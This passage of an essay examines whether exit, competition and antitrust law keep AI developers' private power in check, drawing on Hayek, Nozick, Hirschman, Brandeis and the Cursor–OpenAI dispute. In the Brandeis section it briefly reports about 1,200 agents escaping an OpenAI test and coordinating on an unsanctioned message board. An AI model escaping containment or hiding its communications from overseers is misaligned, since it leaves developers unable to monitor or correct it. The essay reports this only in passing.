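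A rationalist might hate the law just as much, but he would object to letting a chief executive decide which laws her company obeys, because next month she might refuse a warrant for a kidnapper's messages. He would try to get the law repealed or struck down and replaced with a public rule that protected every developer's users equally. He would also ask why the company had kept the conversations and whether it searched them for its own purposes.

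The pluralist is right that repeal could take years and the protesters need protection now, but the rationalist is right that they would be relying on the courage of one executive, who may give in next time or have a less courageous successor. No arrangement completely satisfies both, because a developer strong enough to defy a court's bad orders can also defy its good ones.

The balance changes if the law only makes developers report any break-in by their AI agents within a day. Such a law protects strangers who never agreed to the risk, and it gives the ministry little power over anyone's opinions. The rationalist therefore has the better case for making a company obey, even though a company that refused might well say it was defending its independence from the state. The pluralist would still be right to insist that the reports leave out the names of users who had nothing to do with the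 break-in.

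## Do exit, competition and consent make private AI power safe?

Many classical liberals, who want small government and free markets, would say that this dispute overstates the developer's power. They would argue that a company needs the consent of everyone it deals with and loses customers to rivals if it treats them badly, while only the state can forbid people to leave. For example, an interior ministry can search people's messages without their consent, whereas a developer has only the conversations that people choose to have with its model, which they can stop at any time.

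### Why a customer is not a subject

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that other sellers protect a customer from coercion by any one seller, and other employers protect a worker in the same way. One of his examples was the Hollywood blacklist. After the Second World War the film studios agreed not to hire people they suspected of communism, but the screenwriter Dalton Trumbo went on selling scripts under other names, and one of those scripts won an Oscar in 1957. Friedman thought the blacklist was an attack on freedom. But producers broke it because they wanted good scripts and could make money by doing so. If the government had been the only buyer of scripts, Trumbo could not have kept working as a screenwriter.

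The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that consent can be real even when the options are poor. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a group in which everyone marries the person they like best among those willing to have them. The last man and woman can marry each other or nobody. Nozick said their choice is still voluntary, because the others had a right to make the choices that narrowed it. By the same reasoning, someone who can afford only the cheapest chatbot has no complaint against the companies that charge more.

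In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek defined coercion as controlling someone's circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, she has to serve another person's ends instead of her own. A famous painter who charges too much for a portrait doesn't coerce anyone, since people can live without one. A state can go beyond refusing a sale and use force to stop people from leaving, as East German guards did when they shot people who tried to cross the Berlin Wall. A ChatGPT user can leave by cancelling her subscription.

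Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, applies this optimism to generative AI. He points out that leaders in digital markets often fall suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did when the iPhone and Android phones arrived. He also finds that companies building AI models usually work with several big technology platforms rather than just one. His examples are a good reason to doubt that today's leading developer will still lead in ten years. They are less reassuring about how many companies will share the market, because Apple and Google, which displaced Nokia, still supply the operating systems for nearly all smartphones.

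### Can mobility reduce domination?

Robert Taylor, a political theorist, makes a related argument to republicans, who are usually more suspicious of markets. Republicans tend to favor restraining the powerful by law or giving the people under them a vote. In *Exit Left* (2017), Taylor argues that being able to leave easily also protects people. If a café worker can get an equally good job across the road the same afternoon, her manager can't bully her for long. She doesn't have to rely on his kindness, so this answers the republican objection to the kind master.

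Taylor wants the state to keep markets competitive and to give people the money and training they need to move, because he doesn't assume that markets will provide this mobility on their own. For AI, his approach might mean requiring developers to let users move their saved conversations to a rival, or helping small firms pay to rebuild a product around another model. Both measures would make leaving easier without giving officials control over what models say.

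His argument holds only if people have somewhere better to go. The café worker gains nothing by taking a job across the road if the manager there is just as bad.

### The owner of the spring

Hayek himself allowed that a private owner could coerce people. He imagined settlers who come to an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. When a second spring dries up, they have to do whatever the owner of the remaining spring demands. Hayek called this coercion even if the owner had acquired the spring fairly. He suggested the modest remedy of making such a monopolist charge everyone the same price and treat all customers alike.

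He kept the exception narrow. He did not think an employer coerced someone who took an unpleasant job to avoid hunger, even if no one else would hire them, but he admitted that a manager in a mining town could become a tyrant.

A developer would be in the spring owner's position only if it supplied something people can't do without and can't get elsewhere in time. The best model usually doesn't qualify, because a law student who loses access to it can use the second best. It might qualify when people use models against each other, as when a bank with the second-best model loses money to thieves who have the best.

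A customer's dependence on an AI developer can also grow over time. Suppose a hospital spends three years rebuilding its appointments, records and drug checks around one model. Other models could do the work, but switching would take eight months, and during that time the hospital would depend on the developer as the settlers depend on the owner of the only spring. The hospital had plenty of choice when it signed the contract, as the settlers did when they chose the oasis.

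Nozick offers developers a possible defence. He agreed that the owner of the last water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But he thought a medical researcher who invents a drug may sell it on any terms, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never invented it. A developer seems more like the researcher, because it built its model. The defence is weaker once a hospital has replaced its old system with the model, because losing the model would leave the hospital worse off than if it had never bought it. The defence is also weaker if the developer has bought up chips that rivals needed to build their own models.

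### How much rivalry is there?

The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how long each leading model stays ahead. It combines results from more than 50 tests into one capability index, and a model takes the lead when it scores higher than every earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had taken the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none had held it for as long as 100 days.

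That is a lot of turnover, but the figures are for individual models, so they include cases where a company replaced its own leading model. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini after 96 days, and its GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 after 61. OpenAI's models also held five of the six longest leads. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer without this rule.

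Open-weight models come closest to giving people an independent alternative to closed models, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

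The gap between open-weight and frontier models depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since nobody can train a model on questions they haven't seen.

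Most people who lose access to a developer's best model could instead run a published model that would have been among the best less than a year earlier. This helps them only as long as somebody keeps publishing such models. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which could stop publishing them, and a government elsewhere could ban the models.

There is less choice further down the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell well over half of the world's cloud computing, though that share is for all cloud computing, not just AI. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, but demand for models' output still seems to be growing much faster than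 the capacity to produce it. A business that wants to switch may find that the rival has no spare capacity.

Some developers also rent data centres from their rivals. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, drawing on TechCrunch, says that Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month to use those of SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Barnett would say, with some justification, that such deals let developers enter the market without building everything themselves. But they also make a developer depend on a supplier that may have a reason to want it to fail.

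### What happened to Cursor

A casual user can leave a developer in a few minutes, though she loses some old conversations and has to get used to how another model responds. A business that has built its product on one model has far more to lose, because its own customers may leave when the product no longer runs on that model.

In August 2026 this looked likely to happen to Cursor, a coding tool that offers a choice of AI models. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, the latest the contract allowed, and ruled out supplying any future models.

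OpenAI said it would pull its models from Cursor because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation.

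Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell objected that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Engadget reports that an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, as Friedman would expect a rival to do.

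Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could have kept using them in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) warned that this wouldn't work with some features, including autocomplete and background agents. European law offered little help because, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them. Arguments about exit often overlook these customers too.

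OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off in the end. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would withhold. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal strengthens protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, relays OpenAI's statement that technical progress by the two companies had made the agreement possible. Clubic points out that OpenAI hasn't explained why it became so much more accommodating between August and December.

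A classical liberal can fairly count this as a success, because two companies whose leaders had spent the year fighting in court still found it worth dealing with each other. But Cursor had other suppliers and a very rich owner. A small firm that sells a tutoring program built on one model has neither, and a developer would lose little by dropping it as a customer.

The case also shows why Hayek's remedy is harder to apply to AI than to water. A developer needs to be able to refuse some customers, or it couldn't keep a dangerous model from people who break its rules. Someone then has to decide who has broken them. Here OpenAI decided, and its own coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. OpenAI's distrust of SpaceX may have been justified, but a customer in Cursor's position would want someone other than a competitor to judge that.

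### The law behind the bargain

OpenAI could threaten to withdraw its models only because the law lets it withhold them. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, made the general point in a 1923 essay, *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. He described a man who wants a bag of peanuts that belongs to someone else. The law forbids him to eat them without the owner's permission. Nearly all food belongs to someone, so he needs money to eat, and to get it he usually has to do what an employer wants. The police may never appear, but both sides know the law would be enforced if he took the peanuts.

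Hale concluded that the state already helps set the terms of bargains that look purely private. A legislature can't stay out of them, because whatever property rules it adopts will strengthen one side. He didn't think this made these bargains wrong. Workers who strike also put pressure on people by withholding something, and he wanted the word "coercion" to carry no moral judgement.

For example, developers' terms of service forbid rivals to train models on their output, a practice called distillation, and courts can enforce those terms. If a legislature made the terms unenforceable, rivals could probably catch up faster and customers would have more alternatives, but developers would have less reason to pay for research. If it made them stricter, the leaders might stay ahead for longer. Doing nothing is also a choice, because it keeps the current rules and roughly the current amount of competition.

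Barnett's proposals illustrate Hale's argument. He opposes early antitrust action in AI, but he wants courts or legislatures to give writers and other content owners stronger rights against the companies that train on their work. He may be right on both counts, but in both cases the state is deciding how much bargaining power each party gets, so he can't defend either position simply by saying that it leaves the market alone.

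If all bargaining involves coercion, as Hale argues, calling a developer coercive doesn't distinguish it from a grocer. Hayek could also reply that a general law, known in advance, leaves people freer to plan their lives than a demand aimed at one of them. Hale shows that a customer's consent doesn't settle whether a particular rule is fair, but deciding that still takes a separate argument.

### When the critics leave first

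The economist Albert Hirschman thought that easy exit could make an organisation worse. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes leaving a failing organisation (exit) from trying to change it from within (voice). He had wondered why the Nigerian railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had moved to the lorries. The railway could survive on public money without them, and it no longer had to listen to its most determined critics.

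Something similar can happen inside a developer. A researcher who thinks her company is rushing its safety tests can probably leave for another job, unless unvested shares or a visa keep her there. But the company then loses the person most likely to object. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues, who had left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety, founded Anthropic. They may have shown OpenAI that customers would buy from a more cautious company, but they also gave it another competitor to keep up with. It is hard to know which effect was larger.

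Hirschman thought the possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. OpenAI employees got Sam Altman his job back in 2023 by threatening a mass walkout. But they were choosing their own boss, and outsiders can't count on employees to make the same threat on their behalf.

### When every company creates the same risk

A bystander has no contract to cancel. For example, a runaway AI agent could delay the operation of a hospital patient who has never used AI and did not consent to anything.

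The classical liberals recognised this problem. Friedman wrote about "neighborhood effects", such as a factory that pollutes a stream and so forces people downstream to swap good water for bad. Nozick doubted that paying victims afterwards is always enough, because people who know they might be hurt will be afraid even if they expect compensation. Their case for leaving companies alone was therefore mainly about the people who deal with those companies. Someone can accept that case and still want the law to stop a developer from endangering strangers.

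Having several companies to choose from doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 1% chance every year of causing an accident that closes hospitals. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 4.9%. If five more developers join the market, the chance rises to about 9.6%, though the increase might be smaller, since ten small companies might run no more agents than five large ones. In either case, a worried patient who moves his subscription from one developer to another faces almost the same risk, because all the developers are still running their agents.

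Competition reduces some dangers, mainly those that fall on the buyer. A bank will pay more for an agent that doesn't leak the bank's own files, but it has much less reason to pay for one that won't break into somebody else's. Competition may even make the danger to others worse. If a leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks, a developer that spends an extra month on safety tests could lose more than half of its lead, unless its rivals wait too.

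Hirschman noticed that competing firms with the same fault can exchange their unhappy customers. Each firm loses some customers and gains others, so its sales hold steady and its managers see no reason to fix the fault. If someone leaves OpenAI because she fears badly supervised agents, and moves to a developer that supervises its agents no better, her leaving won't alert either company to the problem.

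Open-weight models create a more awkward conflict, because they help customers leave a developer while giving other people a powerful tool. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A business worried about losing access to OpenAI's models has good reason to welcome GLM. But neither that option nor Taylor's help with moving protects a Firefox user. She needs the browser's makers to deliver their fixes faster, or a rule that every AI developer has to follow.

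## Is the size of AI companies a political danger in itself?

A rule that binds every AI developer has to come from a legislature, and a rich enough company may be able to influence its decisions. Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who fought railway and banking monopolies before he joined the Supreme Court in 1916, thought this made very large companies a threat to self-government. His argument applies even to companies that treat their customers well.

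### What Brandeis had against bigness

"A Curse of Bigness" is a chapter title in Brandeis's *Other People's Money* (1913), a book about bankers. Brandeis said size could become "noxious" because of how a company had grown or what it did with its power, though he didn't call size a crime. He was most suspicious of companies that grew by buying others. The New Haven railway, for instance, had spent over $200 million on stakes in some 121 other companies, including steamship lines and gasworks. Since every such combination concentrates power, he wanted the people proposing it to show that it was justified.

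Twenty years later Brandeis went further. Florida had taxed shops at a rate that rose with the number a company owned, and thirteen companies sued. The Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced in the Federalist Society's *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee* (2024), let Florida charge chains more for having more shops, but not for having them in more than one county. Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, would have let Florida collect the whole tax. He wrote that excessive size could harm a community as much as monopoly, and that a state could limit it just as it limits the weight of lorries. He warned that some corporations were already "able to dominate the state".

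Brandeis also described how the states had lost control of corporations. Most had once capped a company's capital (New York's limit was $2 million until 1881). He thought they gave up the caps because companies could incorporate in New Jersey, which had looser laws, not because anyone had decided the caps were a bad idea. A state that wants to regulate AI may face a similar choice if the developer can build its data centres in a neighbouring state.

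Brandeis was also concerned about how large companies affect citizens. Floridians might believe, he wrote, that chain stores were turning independent shopkeepers into clerks and draining small towns of their vigour. On this view, people learn to govern themselves partly by making decisions at work, so a nation of employees might keep its elections but lose the habit of governing itself. He was mostly reporting what voters might think, and he said that the Court should not judge the wisdom of Florida's tax on chain stores. The dissent is therefore more useful for deciding what a democracy may do about large companies than for understanding how they affect it.

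His other complaint was that nobody can oversee so much. In a later chapter of *Other People's Money*, Brandeis (1914) pointed out that the banker J. P. Morgan had helped direct 48 other corporations while he was supposed to be supervising the New Haven, whose finances and safety had both deteriorated. *Brandeis and Efficiency* (1912), in the socialist newspaper the Daily People, had already answered a version of this argument by saying that an army too large for one captain can be divided among several, all under one field marshal. That is a good reply, and Brandeis's example is of a man who directed too many companies, not of a company that was too large.

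Frontier developers have few employees for their reach, but they can run a great many agents. To keep track of them, a company's leaders need supervisors who report back. The roughly 1,200 agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their unsanctioned message board, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026). Perhaps other AI systems could supervise the agents, if the company can trust those systems. But a much smaller company could also lose track of its agents, so this is only partly a problem of size.

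Brandeis seems to have feared size most when it was combined with control by a few people who don't answer to those they affect. He admired England's Cooperative Wholesale Society, which sold more than almost any American manufacturer, because about 2.75 million people had a direct or indirect say in choosing its directors. He was also suspicious of large governments, and Adelstein's *The Last Autonomist* describes his commitment to small scale and decentralised authority in both government and production. OpenAI looks more like Morgan's railway than like the Cooperative, because its more than one billion users have no vote.

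### Why governments listen to investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought business could influence governments without lobbying. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a "privileged position" because governments need companies to invest and hire. If companies hold back, unemployment rises and voters blame the people in office. Politicians therefore avoid policies that might deter investors, which gives companies what McNaugher, a critic of the book, calls a "business veto". In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland applies the idea to Brandenburg, a German state with a social democratic government, where Tesla opened a giant factory.

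Suppose that a year before an election, a state governor is considering a law on AI safety tests while a developer is deciding where to put a $10 billion data centre. Even if the developer never threatens her, she can work out that her state might lose several thousand construction jobs if she signs the law.

Lindblom's argument is about business in general, so it supports Brandeis less than it appears to. A thousand small investors who all dislike a law can have the same effect as one large investor, and breaking up OpenAI wouldn't stop governors from wanting data centres. Size makes bargaining easier, since one company can offer a particular investment in return for a particular concession. But business's veto over policy isn't absolute, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

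McNaugher reports that Lindblom's remedy was to copy the defence industry, where companies accept considerable government control in return for assured profits. A liberal should be wary of this, because a company whose profits depend on the government has little reason to resist it. The historian Robert Hessen made a broader objection in 1981, which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) reprints. He thought Lindblom would accept the loss of economic freedom if a majority voted for it, and that people are no freer under a majority that decides everything than under a dictator. This is a reason to distrust Lindblom's remedies, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about why politicians defer to investors.

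### Should antitrust law care about politics?

Antitrust law restricts monopolies, mergers and agreements between competitors. The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether antitrust law should address political dangers as well as economic ones.

In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), the legal scholar Robert Bork argued that "the only legitimate goal of antitrust is the maximization of consumer welfare" (quoted in Brietzke's 1979 *Robert Bork, The Antitrust Paradox*). On this view, antitrust law should not target a company's size for political reasons. Bork thought the consumer welfare goal gave judges a common measure for weighing the gains from ending a monopoly against any loss of efficiency. Brietzke said that Bork hadn't met the burden of proof for someone attacking most of the Supreme Court's important antitrust decisions.

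In *The Political Content of Antitrust*, Robert Pitofsky (1979) argued that antitrust law should take political concerns into account. Pitofsky, a law professor who soon joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, agreed that economic aims should come first. But he gave judges three political reasons to worry about economic concentration. The first is that it could create antidemocratic pressures, and the second is that it could leave everyone's welfare to the discretion of a few private individuals. The third, which should appeal even to a classical liberal, is that it could lead to more government, because voters would never leave a few giant companies free of political control.

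Pitofsky asked readers to imagine one family buying the leading newspaper in each of America's twenty largest cities. The papers don't compete with each other, so a test based only on prices might find nothing wrong. He wanted the Sherman Act to be flexible enough to stop the family if Congress failed to act.

Pitofsky agreed with Brandeis only in part. He rejected the "mythic virtues of smallness" and didn't want antitrust law to protect small shops from more efficient rivals, the main purpose of Florida's tax. He also didn't think the law should guarantee a distributor continued access to a supplier's products, so he would probably have given Cursor little help when OpenAI threatened to cut it off.

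Bork's side largely won. In 1979 the Supreme Court cited him when it described the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription". Courts and agencies increasingly used the consumer welfare standard, under which they judge mergers and business conduct by their effects on buyers, chiefly through price, output and quality.

Lina Khan attacked that standard in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" (2017), written while she was a law student. She argued that Amazon had kept prices low while becoming infrastructure its own competitors depended on, and that a focus on short-term prices made this danger hard to see. She wanted regulators to look at the structure of markets as well, and she later chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), the Columbia law professor Tim Wu set out to revive Brandeis's economic vision, in which concentration is inseparable from the nature of democracy.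 *Antimonopoly and American Democracy* (Crane and Novak 2023) describes the revival as having supporters "from right to left".

### A weapon for officials

Many critics of this revival also dislike monopolies, but they worry about how officials would use a law against corporate political power. An attorney general who could block a merger because it gave a developer too much influence over public opinion might threaten to do so unless the developer made its model's answers about his party more favorable.

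A similar suspicion arose in 2017, when the US Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, which owned CNN. President Trump had often attacked CNN. The Cato Institute's *Antitrust's Unconventional Politics* notes that a less charitable observer might see his antitrust policy as a set of vendettas against foes such as CNN and Amazon. The Justice Department lost in 2018 because the judge found it hadn't proved that the merger would harm competition. The consumer welfare standard didn't prevent a lawsuit that looked political, but it gave the judge a clear reason to reject it. Rejecting it would have been harder if the government could have argued that AT&T would gain too much political influence, since CNN was influential.

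Pitofsky conceded much of this, admitting that political values are hard to define or to weigh against efficiency, and that some officials and judges might misapply them. *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law* is more optimistic. It argues that courts could take account of politics in a predictable way, and points out that some founders of the Chicago School (the economists and lawyers whose ideas Bork made famous) themselves saw a political side to antitrust.

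One way to do this is to use a fixed scale, as Florida's tax did. Officials only had to count a chain's shops, not decide whether it was a danger to democracy. Congress might similarly bar any company with more than a set share of the world's AI computing power from buying another AI developer. Such a rule would be crude, and companies would argue about how to measure the share. Officials would also still have some discretion in enforcing it. The chains in the Florida case complained that officials weren't collecting the tax from furniture dealers.

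### A healthy market that Brandeis might fear

AI prices show how much the two approaches can differ. In Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024), OpenAI's antitrust lawyer Haidee Schwartz cited the falling cost of using models as a sign of a highly competitive market. Some prices have fallen further since then, including the price of OpenAI's Luna.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers together sell 100 million units of AI work a year at $10 each. Their total revenue is $1 billion, or $200 million per company if they share it equally. A few years later, two of the developers have gone out of business, the price has fallen to $2, and customers buy 1.5 billion units a year. Total revenue is now $3 billion, or $1 billion for each of the three remaining companies if they also share it equally. Buyers pay 80% less for each unit, but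 each remaining company takes in five times as much money as before.

Someone applying the consumer welfare standard would probably call this a success, but she would want to know whether $2 covers the cost, because a company can sell at a loss to drive out rivals and then raise its prices. American courts normally require evidence both that the price was below cost and that the seller could recover its losses later. She would also check whether the models had got worse, whether customers could still switch, and whether a new developer could still enter the market. If prices rose sharply after the two developers left, and no new ones appeared, she would have reason to change her mind.

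Brandeis would ask how many people decide what the three developers do, and whether a legislature could still pass a law that all three opposed. He couldn't answer either question from the $2 price. The price may even make the developers harder to restrain, if voters rely on the cheap service and fear losing it.

But he would need evidence too, which is harder to find than a price. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Should Antitrust Enforcement Account for Socially Desirable, but Otherwise Anticompetitive, Objectives?* (2021) says that few proposals to use antitrust for wider social aims rest on solid evidence. Pitofsky admitted there was little or no data on whether a few large firms have more political influence than an association of small ones. He expected that the large firms would, because cartels with many members are hard to hold together. Car dealers are a counterexample,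 since they are mostly small or medium-sized businesses and have persuaded many American states to stop carmakers from selling directly to the public.

A researcher could compare how often legislatures do what the largest developers ask with how often they grant the same requests from smaller companies. Individual cases are hard to interpret. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta had criticised it, but many start-ups and some academics had criticised it too. He signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. Brandeis's fear would look exaggerated for AI if legislatures regularly passed rules that the biggest developers opposed. If officials kept dropping rules after a developer hinted that it might build elsewhere, low prices would do little to answer his concern.

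### What the competition authorities have done

Most competition disputes over AI have been about markets, not political power. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They reported that the cloud companies had gained rights in return for their investments, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' computing services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The head of Britain's competition authority had warned of an "interconnected web" of AI investments, but in March 2025 the authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger.

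Barnett thinks much of this scrutiny is premature. He compares regulators to the "PreCrime" police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they haven't committed yet. Regulators argue that a company with a dominant platform can use it to take over a neighbouring market. Barnett thinks the partnerships are more likely a sensible division of labour, in which one company supplies money and computers and the other expertise. He adds that digital platforms have generally made things cheaper, such as satellite navigation, which is now free.

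The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of the industry, sees the same partnerships as evidence of concentration. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, it observed that the list of leading companies had hardly changed in two years, and that the supposed challengers relied on the largest ones for money and computing power. The institute thinks the question to ask is whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful.

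Barnett and AI Now are partly answering different questions. He may be right that customers have benefited, and AI Now could still be right that too few people control the technology. But AI Now weakened its case by claiming in the same report that AI was a bubble with no profitable uses. A bubble can do plenty of damage, but companies about to collapse are unlikely to end up ruling society. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that by the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Valuations don't measure profit, but investors with a lot to lose evidently disagreed with AI Now.

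The courts have moved some way towards Barnett's view. In 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, as Barnett mentions, report any investment it made in an AI company. In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. But he barred exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine or its Gemini AI app, and ordered the company to share some search data with rivals. Two months later another judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta held a monopoly in social networking, because people now spend so much time on TikTok and YouTube.

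Some newer disputes are about access to customers. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into iPhones shut out rival chatbots. In December the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was unfairly keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. Musk's suit is hard to describe as a small company fighting large ones, since he is the richest man in the world.

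Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may be a better test of Brandeis's ideas. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed the deal, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave Hugging Face open. Much of what Hugging Face offers is free, so a regulator would learn little from its prices. Under the ordinary standard, she could still ask whether Nvidia might make models run better on its own chips than on its competitors'. Brandeis would ask why the company that designs most of the chips should also own the main place where people publish open-weight models. He would make Nvidia show what public good the purchase served, whereas American merger law usually requires the government to show harm.

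### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Breaking up companies or blocking mergers spreads power more widely, but it can also speed up the race that makes developers reluctant to spend longer on testing. The developers might all prefer a slower race but be unwilling to slow down alone.

An agreement between AI developers to spend another month on testing works much like a price agreement between two bakers in a small town. Each baker would like to charge more for bread but fears losing customers to the other. If they agree on a higher price, they have formed a cartel, which antitrust law forbids because their customers pay for it. The developers' agreement differs in that it may protect people who aren't customers at all, a benefit that antitrust law isn't well suited to counting. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected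 the public from unsafe engineering.

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that developers coordinate their pace and admit outside evaluators, and said the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, like Altman and Musk, endorsed a variation of the plan within hours. The request seems to have grown by 7 October. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

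Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat such a plan as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that an existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had created a problem for themselves by the way they described the plan. He said they could have proposed to write safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect. By contrast, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe because they increase output and competition.

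Antitrust enforcers mostly saw no need for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Khan, his predecessor, also thought the existing laws were enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said those laws don't prohibit genuine work on safety. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and that they had been doing so for weeks.

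Distinguishing between the kinds of agreement companies might make resolves part of this disagreement. Mondaq cites a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. By the same reasoning, a developer that finds a way to bypass models' safeguards can probably warn the others. An agreement about when to release models or how fast to improve them is much riskier legally, because developers compete on both. Updated guidance from the agencies would help, but it couldn't stop a private company from suing.

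A safety agreement between companies can also make products less safe. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers might likewise agree on a month of testing and then treat it as the maximum. A liberal should therefore want any such agreement to set a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

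Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. But that incentive does little to protect people who aren't customers.

Brandeis would probably have distrusted the plan because of who was making it. When J. P. Morgan's bank defended its hold on American finance, it said the country needed the big banks to "cooperate", which Brandeis considered a euphemism. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected in September 2026 to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Gomez has an interest in the matter because he competes with those companies, but that doesn't make him wrong.

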